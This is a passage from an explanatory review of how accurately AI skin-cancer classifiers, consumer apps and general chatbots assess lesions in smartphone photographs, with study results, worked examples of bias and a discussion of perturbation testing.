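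The collection has 208 photographs of light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II), 207 of dark skin (types V and VI) and 241 of skin in between. For each lesion on dark skin, the researchers looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, from about the same date. When they couldn't find one, they accepted a similar type of disease.

The researchers tested ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a network trained only on the dermoscopic images in HAM10000. Three dermatologists also judged each photograph. The table gives AUCs.

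| | Original test | All of DDI | Light skin | Dark skin | Common diseases | Common, light skin | Common, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

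ModelDerm's AUC fell by about as much as the HAM10000 network's, even though only the HAM10000 network had moved from dermoscopic images to photographs. A classifier's AUC can therefore fall a lot on smartphone photographs for reasons other than a change of image type. The comparison doesn't show that the change was harmless, because the two networks' original tests differed. The HAM10000 network also had a severe threshold problem, which AUC doesn't measure. It detected only 6% of the cancers, compared with 68% in its original test.

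Part of the drop comes from rare diseases. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed diagnoses that affect fewer than about one person in 10,000, the AUC rose by 0.09 for ModelDerm, 0.08 for DeepDerm and 0.04 for the HAM10000 network. These gains are between a sixth and a third of what each model had lost.

Rare diseases also complicate the comparison by skin tone, because the dark-skin group had far more rare cancers. The matching kept the proportion of malignant lesions nearly equal, but 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. Among common diseases, the gap in AUC disappeared for ModelDerm and the dermatologists but remained for the other two classifiers. With only 16 common cancers on dark skin, these figures are too imprecise to show how much of the original gap came from skin tone.

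Sensitivity differed more between light and dark skin than AUC did. DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin, but its specificity was higher on dark skin (68%, compared with 38%). Its scores were evidently lower for dark skin, and a different threshold would correct some of the difference in sensitivity. A clinic that used the original threshold would still have harmed patients.

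Fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new images, closed the gap. The researchers fine-tuned on 60% of DDI, tested on a held-out 20%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm then averaged an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network averaged 0.74 and 0.77. The test photographs came from the same clinics as the new training photographs, so the networks could adapt to the phones, the patients and the diseases together. We therefore can't tell from the improvement which of these had caused the errors.

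In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease. They trained a network on dermoscopic images from HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, then kept its features fixed and trained only a new last step for each test. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the eight diagnoses it was originally trained on. On SCIN, a collection of photographs that members of the US public took of their own skin, it was 0.21 across seven broad groups of disease, where guessing would give 0.14. Most SCIN photographs show conditions, such as eczema and infections, that were not in the network's original training images. On DDI, accuracy was lowest for the lightest skin-tone group, 0.14 below the best group.

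Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. But the move to SCIN also replaced dermoscopic images with ordinary photographs, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.21 combines the effect of different patients and diseases with the effect of a different type of image. The skin-tone figure is also uncertain because it comes from 55 to 77 test images per group, and chance alone will produce some difference between the best and worst of three groups that small.

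### Age, body site and clinic within dermoscopy

Dermoscopic classifiers also get worse on new dermoscopic images, as expected if case mix matters. ADAE's specificity was only 13.1% on the dermoscopic images in MIDAS. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the balanced accuracy of the best algorithm in the 2019 ISIC competition fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of cases to 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety in clinics. Diagnoses missing from the training images were especially difficult.

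In *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*, Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues (2023) sorted dermoscopic images of melanomas and nevi by the patient's age, the part of the body and the source. They trained a network on HAM10000 images from patients over 30 with lesions on the torso, arms or legs, then tested it on the other groups. They show the scores only in a chart, but the same team repeated the experiment and gave exact figures in *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues, 2023).

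| Test group | Melanomas | Nevi | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, aged 30 or under | 25 | 532 | 0.65 |
| HAM10000, over 30, head or neck | 99 | 121 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000, over 30, palms or soles | 15 | 203 | 0.82 |
| Barcelona, over 30, torso or limbs | 1,918 | 2,721 | 0.65 |
| New York, over 30, torso or limbs | 565 | 1,282 | 0.51 |

The table has no results for new patients from the training group, so it doesn't give the exact size of any drop. It shows that results varied widely by age and body site within a single collection of dermoscopic images. The figures for young patients and for palms and soles are rough, because those groups contained only 25 and 15 melanomas.

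The network did no better than guessing on the New York images, although the patients were in the same age range and the lesions were on the same parts of the body as in training. Fogelberg and colleagues call a change of clinic a technical shift and a change of age or body site a biological one, but a change of clinic combines both kinds. The images from the three sources differed in brightness, contrast, colour and blur, and the clinics also had different patients. Melanomas made up 10% of the training group, 31% of the New York group and 41% of the Barcelona group.

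The team's measurements suggest that the look of the images was not the only problem. By two measures of similarity, the Barcelona images differed more from the training images than the New York images did, yet the network performed better on the Barcelona images.

### How much accuracy returns when the mix is corrected

*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of the effect of disease mix. The researchers tested a Google classifier on cases that clinics around San Francisco had sent to Stanford dermatologists for advice. It had been trained on 41,290 earlier cases from other sources. For each case, the classifier receives up to six photographs and the answers to 25 questions about the patient, then ranks 419 possible skin conditions. The researchers counted an answer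 as correct if the leading diagnosis from a panel of three dermatologists was among the classifier's top three.

Clinic staff photographed 1,681 of the patients with phones, and another 569 patients sent in pictures they took with their own phones. Infections were more common in the Stanford cases than in the classifier's training cases, while acne, eczema, nevi and contact dermatitis were less common. Rikhye and colleagues resampled the Stanford cases to match the training mix. They also resampled test cases from the classifier's original sources to match the Stanford mix.

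| Test cases | Accuracy with their own mix | Accuracy with the other mix |
|---|---|---|
| Original sources | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Stanford, photographs by clinic staff | 73.6% | 83.6% |
| Stanford, photographs by patients | 70.7% | 79.1% |

Before any adjustment, accuracy was 9 points lower on the clinic staff's photographs than on cases from the original sources, and about 12 points lower on the patients' photographs. Adjusting the Stanford cases to match the training data's mix of patients and diseases removed the entire gap for clinic staff and about 70% of it for patients. Adjusting the original cases to match the Stanford mix lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, about 40% of the gap for clinic staff and 30% for patients.

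As in the invented example, the answer depends on the direction of the comparison. The study is good evidence that disease mix contributes to the drop, but the mix could account for anywhere from about a third to nearly all of it. The resampled figures are also uncertain by about five points either way.

In the retraining experiments, adding a random selection of Stanford cases to the training set raised accuracy on the clinic staff's photographs from 72.6% to 74.2%. Adding cases selected to favour conditions that were scarce in the original training set raised it to 83.7%. Both additions would have introduced the network to Stanford's photographs, so most of the selected cases' extra improvement must have come from the choice of diseases. The difference was smaller on patients' photographs, where accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.1% with the random cases and to 80.2% with the selected ones.

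The classifier can also improve without training on any new photographs. Adjusting its scores for the mix of diagnoses at Stanford raised accuracy by 4 points on the clinic staff's photographs and 8 points on the patients'. The researchers needed a fifth of the Stanford cases to calculate the adjustment, so a new clinic would still have to collect some diagnoses.

Rikhye and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that the classifier works equally well whoever takes the photographs. The Stanford dermatologists agreed with the panel more often on cases photographed by patients (87%) than on those photographed by clinic staff (79%), which suggests that the patients' cases were easier. Yet the classifier was no more accurate on them. On cases where all three panel members agreed, it was right for 82% of those photographed by clinic staff and 72% of those photographed by patients,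 while the Stanford dermatologists were right for more than 90% of both.

The panel also worked from the photographs. If a picture hid an important sign, the panel and the classifier could make the same mistake, and the study would count the classifier's answer as correct. This could make poor photography look less harmful than it is.

More importantly, this classifier had learned mainly from ordinary photographs. The study measures the effect of disease mix when a classifier moves from one set of ordinary photographs to another, so it can't show how much of the drop disease mix would explain for a classifier trained on dermoscopic images.

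### What paired images can settle

The study by Vollmer and colleagues used paired images, which keep the patients and diseases the same, so it is stronger evidence of whether changing the type of image harms a classifier's performance than a comparison between two collections.

How much sensitivity falls still depends on which lesions are in the pairs. In Heidelberg, it fell by about 28 points both overall and for melanoma, but by 34 for basal cell carcinoma. In a clinic with nine basal cell carcinomas for every melanoma and no other cancers, the same losses would lower overall sensitivity by about 34 points. Researchers can make this adjustment if they report results for each disease. The Heidelberg figure for basal cell carcinoma, however, is based on only 35 lesions.

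Paired images from clinics can't show what happens when patients photograph themselves. Clinicians usually take both pictures, and someone has already decided that the lesion is worth examining. A patient at home may photograph a different spot, hold the phone at arm's length or use a mirror to see their back.

In a better study, patients would photograph a lesion at home shortly before an appointment. A clinician would then photograph the same lesion with the same phone and take a dermoscopic image. Comparing the two phone pictures would show how much the patient's technique and surroundings matter, and comparing the clinician's two pictures would show the effect of leaving out the dermatoscope. To represent app users, the study would also have to include people who had not been referred by a doctor.

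## How accurate are consumer skin-checking apps?

Murad Alam's group at Northwestern University tested ten skin-checking apps that were available in April 2026, using photographs of 110 benign lesions and 83 cancerous or precancerous ones from 193 patients. No app reached both a sensitivity of 90% (how well it catches cancers) and a specificity of 80% (how well it clears harmless lesions). The results appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in December 2026.

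*Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a Russian-language news report (Гоменюк, 2026), states that the apps' sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and their specificity from 0% to 80%. The least sensitive app flagged 35 of the 83 lesions, and the most sensitive flagged 80. Two apps exceeded 90% sensitivity, but only by flagging nearly everything, and an app that flagged every picture would have 100% sensitivity yet be useless.

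The apps differed even more on melanoma. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports that one app missed all 20 melanomas. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because an app that detected only 17% of such melanomas would miss 20 in a row about once in 40 tries. Two apps detected every melanoma, but their specificity was no more than 15%. If that specificity refers to the 110 benign lesions, each raised at least 94 false alarms.

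The researchers tested all ten apps on the same patients, so the differences between them come from the apps and not from the case mix. But they uploaded photographs from a clinic, two for each patient, so the test leaves out errors users make when taking pictures, such as failing to focus in dim light or to capture a mole on their own back. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) also used stored pictures, uploading 102 photographs from DDI to ChatGPT and three apps.

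Home users would probably take worse photographs than the clinic did, which would make the apps less accurate. They would also photograph many more spots that are obviously harmless, which could raise specificity. The Northwestern test can't show which effect is larger or why an app failed. A classifier trained on dermoscopic images can lose sensitivity on ordinary photographs, as Moleanalyzer pro did, but poor training or a badly chosen threshold can also make a classifier fail.

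### The record up to 2020

Earlier tests were smaller. Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, looked for every study published up to April 2019 in which an app's own algorithm judged photographs taken without a magnifying attachment. They found nine, which analysed an average of 91 lesions each. Researchers took the photographs in seven studies, and the other two used archived pictures. Patients chose which lesions to have checked in only two studies, and a researcher took the photographs in both.

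One study had only 15 lesions, five of them melanomas. SkinScan, a predecessor of the Dutch app SkinVision, rated none of the five as high risk and only one as medium risk. Different apps also gave conflicting advice about the same lesions.

SkinVision had the best results in the review. This table shows how its results varied with the app version and the choice of lesions. Clinicians took all the photographs, and only a high-risk rating counted as a flag.

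| Version of SkinVision | Lesions tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 144 pigmented, 26 of them melanomas | 73% | 83% |
| Original | 108 pigmented and unpigmented, 35 of them cancers or precancers | 26% | 75% |
| Revised | The same 144 | 88% | 79% |
| Revised | The same 108 | 71% | 56% |
| Revised, with a questionnaire | The same 108 | 80% | 78% |

The app's original version had a sensitivity of 73% for melanomas among pigmented lesions, but only 26% for cancers and precancers in the mixed group. Clinicians took both sets of photographs, so the difference is most likely due to the mix of diseases. Revising the app for unpigmented lesions recovered most of the lost sensitivity but made false alarms much more common, as one would expect if the revision worked partly by lowering the threshold for flagging a lesion.

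The questionnaire included questions about the lesion's texture and the patient's symptoms. It raised both sensitivity and specificity, which changing the threshold cannot do, so the answers must have supplied information that the app had not obtained from the photograph. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the test included only 35 cancers and precancers.

A later SkinVision study reported a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 78.3%. Freeman and colleagues doubt these figures because of how the researchers selected the lesions. Of the 285 cancers and precancers, 195 came from earlier studies in which experts took the photographs. The other 90 were melanomas that app users had reported, but only after the app had rated them as medium or high risk. Even if the app detected all 90, it must have detected about 93% of the other 195, so the selection of users' melanomas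 explains little of the high sensitivity. The specificity is less certain because it was calculated from about 6,000 lesions that a dermatologist judged benign from a single picture.

An app that is accurate in a study can still raise many false alarms in use. Freeman and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 1,000 adults, 30 of whom have a melanoma, who use an app with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%. The app would miss four of the melanomas and wrongly flag more than 200 people. Only about one in nine people who received a warning would have a melanoma. The proportion would be much lower in the general public, where far fewer than 3% of people have a melanoma.

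### What happens to pictures that an app cannot read

Many apps give no result for a picture that is blurred, badly framed or otherwise unsuitable. In the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, the share of lesions without a usable result ranged from 1.6% to 45.2%. Most of the researchers left these lesions out of their calculations, which can make an app look more accurate than it is.

Take an invented test with 40 cancers and 160 benign lesions.

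| Result from the app | Cancers | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 27 |
| Cleared | 3 | 109 |
| No result | 10 | 24 |

Among lesions that got a result, the app caught 27 of 30 cancers (90% sensitivity) and cleared 109 of 136 benign lesions (80% specificity). But 40 people had cancer, and the app warned only 27 of them. If everyone without a result does nothing, the sensitivity in practice is 68%.

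If people who got no answer saw a doctor instead, 37 of the 40 people with cancer would get medical attention (93%), but so would 51 of the 160 people with benign lesions, and specificity would fall to 68%. The published figures of 90% and 80% match neither case. Researchers need to know what people do when an app gives no answer to calculate its real performance.

The missing lesions are also unlikely to be a random sample. Freeman and colleagues report that the lesions researchers found hard to photograph included large lesions, ulcerated tumours and lesions in skin folds. Ulceration can be a sign of cancer, so cancers may be overrepresented among the unreadable pictures.

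The highest rate of unreadable pictures came from a Dutch study at a public skin cancer day. Visitors chose up to two lesions each, and researchers made up to five attempts to photograph each lesion. SkinVision still gave no result for 90 of 199 lesions. Among the other 109, it rated as high-risk 6 of the 9 that an expert considered malignant or precancerous, a sensitivity of 67%. If such lesions were equally common among the 90 without a result, that group would have included about seven more, and the app would have flagged only 6 of about 16.

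Excluding lesions that an app rates inconsistently can also inflate its measured accuracy. The German study of the original SkinVision began with 195 lesions, each photographed at least three times. It excluded 20 because the photographs were unusable and another 31 because the app gave different ratings to photographs of the same lesion. The remaining 144 are the pigmented lesions in the table above. Someone who takes one photograph at home can't know whether a second would get a different rating.

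It is safer for an app to reject a bad picture than to score it. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, a 2023 study of SkinVision, describes an automatic check that the photograph is sharp and the lesion is centred and easy to see. Such checks reject some pictures even when clinicians take them with a dermoscopic lens. In the recent DERM+ trial, 82 of 1,074 images failed, according to HealthDay. Researchers should report how many pictures an app rejected and how many of those showed cancer.

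### When a clinician holds the phone

An Austrian research group tested closely related versions of the software behind SkinScreener, an app made by medaia in Graz, first on photographs taken by a dermatologist and then on photographs taken by users. The app rates each lesion as low, medium or high risk, and the researchers counted a medium or high rating as a flag.

In the first study, *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting* (Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues, 2023), a dermatologist photographed 1,171 lesions on 238 patients between 2018 and 2019. The dermatologist used one of five phone models, with the flash on, from about 15 cm away. The first attempt usually produced a usable picture.

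The simpler of the two networks tested classified the whole picture and had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 90.3%. The other first located the lesions in the picture and then classified each one separately. It had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 94.9%, but was tested only on the 552 lesions photographed after it became available.

These results are far better than any app achieved in the Northwestern test, but the lesions were probably easier to classify because the dermatologists deliberately included clearly benign ones. The group that the app was supposed to flag contained 168 atypical moles and 115 actinic keratoses as well as 196 cancers. Including them did not inflate the sensitivity, since the simpler network flagged 181 of the 190 cancers for which it gave a result, also about 95%, including 18 of 19 melanomas.

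Pathologists examined tissue from only 165 of the lesions. For most of the others, the app's result was compared with the opinion of two dermatologists who had examined the patient with a dermatoscope, so a cancer that they and the app both overlooked would not count as a miss.

*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, a prospective study from 2022, tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The app classified lesions as suspected melanoma more often than any other method in the study. Its measured accuracy depended heavily on the reference used. Compared with the combined judgement of dermatologists and two professional imaging systems, its sensitivity was 41.3% and its specificity 82.9%. Compared with the pathology results for 61 lesions, its sensitivity was 83.3% and its specificity 60.0%.

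Neither pair of figures reliably estimates how many melanomas the app would catch. The combined judgement included suspicions that no biopsy had confirmed, so some apparent misses may have been harmless moles. The pathology results are more trustworthy, but their percentages come from small counts, 5 of 6 melanomas and 33 of 55 other lesions. One more missed melanoma would have lowered sensitivity to 67%.

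Tobias Sangers and colleagues tested the SkinVision app prospectively in 2022 and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 70%. At that sensitivity, the app would miss about one cancer or precancer in eight. The 2023 SkinVision study cites these results and a second validation with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 78%. The second set of figures matches the study that Freeman and colleagues criticised for its selection of lesions.

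### When users take the photographs

The second Austrian study, *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application for the Risk Assessment* (Kränke, Efferl and colleagues, 2025), drew a random sample from 12,766 photographs that SkinScreener users had taken with their own phones and submitted in the summer of 2021. Three dermatologists rated the risk of each lesion from the photograph without knowing the app's rating. The table compares the results with those of the better network in the clinic.

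| | Clinic | App users |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the photograph | A dermatologist, with one of five phone models | The user, with their own phone |
| Lesions | 552 | 1,428 |
| Correct answer based on | Two dermatologists who saw the patient, or pathology | Three dermatologists who saw the photograph |
| Sensitivity | 96.4% | 76.9% |
| Specificity | 94.9% | 80.9% |

The published figures imply that the dermatologists considered about 307 of the users' lesions suspicious. The app flagged 236 of these and missed 71. It also flagged about 214 of the 1,121 lesions that the dermatologists considered benign.

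Sensitivity and specificity both fell, so a new threshold could not restore the clinic's results. In the Heidelberg study, by contrast, switching to close-up photographs lowered sensitivity but raised specificity. Kränke and colleagues suggest that the users' pictures were more often overexposed or otherwise flawed. The false alarms included scratched lesions and lesions with a lot of red.

But the photography may not explain the whole drop. The clinic's patients were 66 years old on average, and many were at high risk of skin cancer, while the researchers assume that the app's users were mostly younger. The standard of comparison also changed, and the three dermatologists who rated the users' lesions initially all agreed on only 63% of them. Mistakes in their ratings would lower the measured sensitivity and specificity of even a perfect app.

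A senior dermatologist later re-examined the 71 misses and decided that the app had been right about 22 of them. Removing those 22 from the suspicious group would raise sensitivity from 77% to about 83%. That figure is probably too high, because the dermatologist knew the app's ratings and reviewed only cases in which the app and the panel had disagreed. A similar review of the lesions on which they agreed might have found some that both had misjudged.

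The study also left out many of the photographs that users struggle with, removing 139 of the 1,567 sampled lesions for reasons that included poor focus, hair over the lesion and low contrast with the surrounding skin. It also excluded people with dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI). One of the four researchers worked for medaia during the study, and another joined the company afterwards. The researchers conclude that such apps are reliable when non-professionals use them, which is hard to reconcile with the app missing nearly a quarter of the lesions that the reference panel found suspicious.

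Despite these problems, this is the more relevant of the two Austrian studies for someone checking their skin with a phone at home. A study with pathology results for users' photographs would be better, but it would be difficult because researchers can't ethically biopsy every harmless spot that worries an app user. They would have to follow the lesions they didn't biopsy for months or years.

### Does having an app lead to more cancers being found?

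A randomised trial can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing people who have an app with people who don't. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports the first results of the SPOT trial, which Marlies Wakkee of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam presented at a European conference in 2026. Her team invited about 226,000 adults with the same Dutch health insurer, and just over 19,000 agreed to take part. The researchers gave one group free access to SkinVision for a year and told the other group, which had no access, to see their general practitioner about any lesion that worried them.

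| Within 12 months | With the app | Without the app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% | 0.10 |
| Precancerous lesion | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.23 |
| Healthcare visit for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | below 0.001 |

Access to the app led to about 13 more people per 1,000 seeking care for benign lesions, with no clear increase in cancers found. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit, because if the two groups were about the same size, its results are compatible with anything from no difference to about eight extra diagnoses of any skin cancer per 1,000 people. Melanoma was too rare for a useful comparison, with perhaps 25 to 30 cases in each group.

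Wakkee suspects that joining a skin cancer study made people in the control group more likely to have their skin checked. Participants in both groups were almost three times as likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous lesion as people who hadn't responded to the invitation. This may also be because people already worried about a lesion were more willing to join. Either explanation would make the control group unlike the general public.

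The trial measures what happens when people can use SkinVision, including how they take the photographs and what they decide to do afterwards. It does not measure the classifier's sensitivity. An accurate app might find no additional cancers if people ignored its warnings or would have gone to the doctor anyway. SkinVision also has dermatologists who check users' pictures, so the result applies to the whole service rather than the classifier alone. The company supported the trial.

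In an earlier study of insurance claims, Wakkee's team compared 18,960 SkinVision users with 56,880 non-users. Users were more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous lesion, but also with a benign one. The study was not randomised, so the difference could simply reflect who downloads the app. Wakkee said that some users are very worried about their skin.

False reassurance is harder to study. Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their general practitioner about a lesion whether they would still go if the app rated it low risk, and half said no. The team is now studying what people actually do, because an app's missed cancers do the most harm when its users would otherwise have seen a doctor.

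### Certification and DERM Zero

In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that DERM Zero, a new version of its skin cancer software, had been certified for use on a standard smartphone. Earlier versions of DERM used dermoscopic images, which clinicians took with a lens attached to the phone. The company says that DERM Zero assesses lesions autonomously and is a class III medical device, the highest-risk class under European rules.

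In its published tests, DERM scored only dermoscopic images, so the results do not show how accurate DERM Zero is on plain smartphone photographs. In the DERM+ trial, DERM detected 93.7% of melanomas and at least 99% of the two common carcinomas, with a specificity of 24.4% among benign lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy. Assessing DERM Zero would require Skin Analytics to publish its sensitivity and specificity on smartphone photographs, along with who took them and how many the software rejected.

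European certification used to require very little evidence. Under the old Medical Device Directive, skin-checking apps were in class I, the lowest-risk class. Their makers could apply the CE mark, which permits sale in the EU, after declaring that the product met the essential requirements, without inspection by an outside body. Freeman and colleagues concluded that this system did not adequately protect the public.

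The Medical Device Regulation, which has replaced the directive, can put such apps in higher classes that require outside inspection. SkinScreener has a class IIa certificate under the new rules. A CE mark is still not a measure of accuracy. SkinScreener's certificate is the same whether a dermatologist or a user takes the photograph, but the app's measured sensitivity was about 20 percentage points lower with users' pictures.

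Many apps in the European stores disclose little about how well they work. A task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology counted 38 AI apps for skin cancer screening in 2026, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026). Only 12 (32%) disclosed any clinical validation, and few reported the certification that a diagnostic tool should have. Five addressed whether the app works equally well across devices and groups of people. Most developers didn't answer the task force's requests for documents, so some may have evidence they haven't made public.

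In the United States, an app marketed with a medical claim counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers what harm it could do if it malfunctioned. The FDA had not approved any consumer app for assessing skin cancer risk by early 2020, when Freeman and colleagues published their review. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, had fined the sellers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for claiming without good evidence that the apps could assess melanoma risk.

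### General chatbots

People can also show a photograph of a mole to a general chatbot. *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in March 2026 on 100 close-ups of biopsied lesions, half of them malignant. The researchers asked each model for a verdict of benign or malignant and a level of confidence.

| Model | Cancers caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 | AUC |
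|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 | 9 | 0.745 |
| Gemini 3 | 24 | 3 | 0.798 |
| Grok 4 | 26 | 9 | 0.781 |

All three models missed about half of the 50 cancers, and they all missed the same 20. The AUCs are well above chance, so the models' confidence levels contained some useful information. A lower threshold would have caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms. But someone who asks a chatbot about a mole gets a written answer and has no threshold to adjust. When Gemini 3 called a cancer benign, its stated confidence averaged 85%.

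The pictures came from ISIC 2024, a collection of crops from whole-body photographs. Andrei and colleagues chose sharp, well-lit ones to imitate good smartphone photographs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform on the pictures that patients actually take.

Several newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to classify the images. Refusal would protect users from a wrong diagnosis, but when dermatologist Magnus Lynch asked two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, about 200 lesions in October 2026, neither refused any.

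*A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested chatbots on biopsied lesions from MILK10k. The chatbots received a close-up and a dermoscopic image of each lesion and had to choose one of six diagnoses or answer "unsure". For comparison, Lynch fine-tuned Inception v3, a small network design from 2015, on 68,011 dermoscopic images and close-ups from the ISIC Archive. The table shows how many lesions each system diagnosed correctly.

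| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Nevus | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The small network named the disease correctly 62% of the time, clearly better than the 42% for each chatbot. Lynch removed the test lesions, and all other pictures of the same patients, from the network's training data. The network still had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of images from the same archive, probably including some from the same clinics. Its lead could be smaller on pictures from elsewhere.

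Naming the disease is also a different task from deciding who needs a doctor. GPT-6 Astra labelled 8 of the 30 melanomas correctly and another 14 as basal cell carcinomas, a diagnosis that would also give a patient reason to seek care. It therefore classified at least 22 of the 30 as some form of cancer. The small network labelled 14 of the 30 as a nevus or a seborrhoeic keratosis, both of which are harmless. If patients had relied only on the first-choice diagnosis, the small network would have falsely reassured more people with melanoma than GPT-6 Astra would.

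In doing this, GPT-6 Astra wrongly diagnosed many lesions as cancer. It called 75 lesions basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were. Both chatbots also made dangerous mistakes by calling cancer benign. They diagnosed an early melanoma on an ear as a seborrhoeic keratosis and advised that the patient could go home without treatment or follow-up.

Lynch did not test the chatbots on the close-up and the dermoscopic image separately, so the experiment can't show how much they depend on the dermoscopic image. Someone at home usually has only the close-up. Testing each chatbot on the same 200 lesions with only the close-up, then with only the dermoscopic image, would show the difference. The small network scored the two images separately, but Lynch combined the scores and gave most of the weight to dermoscopy, so its 62% is not an estimate for smartphone photographs either.

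## Do blur and colour perturbations predict failures on real photographs?

Testing an app on patients' own photographs is slow and difficult. It is much easier to take dermoscopic images with known diagnoses, blur or darken them with software, and count how many more the classifier gets wrong. Researchers call these artificial changes synthetic perturbations, and some use the increase in errors to predict how the classifier will perform on phone photographs.

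Nobody appears to have checked whether blur and colour perturbations predict a classifier's failures on real skin images. Repeat photographs of the same lesions and studies of other kinds of image suggest that perturbation tests show roughly how a classifier handles similar faults, such as real blur. There is little reason to think they predict how it performs on photographs taken without a dermatoscope.

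### How a perturbation test works

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, built perturbation tests for 12 collections of medical images. The skin collection, DermaMNIST, is a standardised version of HAM10000, so all its images are dermoscopic. The researchers chose 15 changes for it:

- three kinds of blur, from poor focus, movement and zooming
- four kinds of random noise
- higher and lower brightness, and higher and lower contrast
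- JPEG compression and low resolution
- black corners, like those around a dermatoscope's round field, and printed characters, like those some cameras add

They applied each of the 15 changes at five strengths, producing 75 altered versions of every test image. They list brightness and contrast under "color", but none of the changes makes a picture redder or bluer, so the test doesn't imitate a warm lamp or incorrect white balance.

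Choosing how strong to make each perturbation is partly guesswork. A weak change may have no measurable effect, and a strong one may produce a picture that no camera would take. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, checked their choices for microscope images by showing experts 135 altered images from each of two collections. The experts thought 127 images from the first collection and 130 from the second could occur in practice, and could still recognise 118 and 127 respectively. Dermatologists could check altered skin images in the same way.

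Di Salvo and colleagues then measure how much accuracy the classifier loses. Suppose a new network gets 25% of the original images wrong and 40% of the blurred ones, while an older reference network gets 30% and 50% wrong. The new network's blur score would be 40/50, or 0.80, and its relative score would be (40 − 25)/(50 − 30), or 0.75. Both scores are below 1, so the new network makes fewer errors on blurred images and loses less accuracy to blur than the reference network. The researchers average each network's error rates over the diagnoses so that common moles don't dominate the result.

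Another measure is how often the classifier changes its answer. Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if equal numbers switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A patient who took two pictures of the same mole could then get conflicting advice.

*Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) tested four network designs on chest X-rays and on skin images from five sources in the ISIC Archive. It varied the images' brightness, contrast, gamma (which mainly affects the midtones), sharpness and blur. In most cases AUC hardly changed, but sensitivity and the false-alarm rate shifted at a fixed threshold, so looking only at AUC can miss the damage.

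### Training for the test

Developers often alter their training images in the same ways, a practice called data augmentation. Di Salvo and colleagues measured how much this improves an 18-layer network's results on the altered skin images.

| Training | AUC on altered skin images |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.781 |
| RandAugment, a general set of changes | 0.822 |
| The test's own changes, leaving out the kind being tested | 0.849 |
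| All of the test's own changes | 0.944 |

To get the third figure, the researchers sorted the changes into five groups and tested the network on a group left out of its training. For example, they tested a network on blurred images after training it without any. More than half of the 0.163 gain disappeared.

A classifier may score well on a perturbation test simply because its training included the same changes. If a developer augments the training images with blur and then reports that the classifier withstands blur, the result is weak evidence that it will cope with glare, a tilted phone or anything else the training left out.

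### Artificial changes compared with repeat photographs

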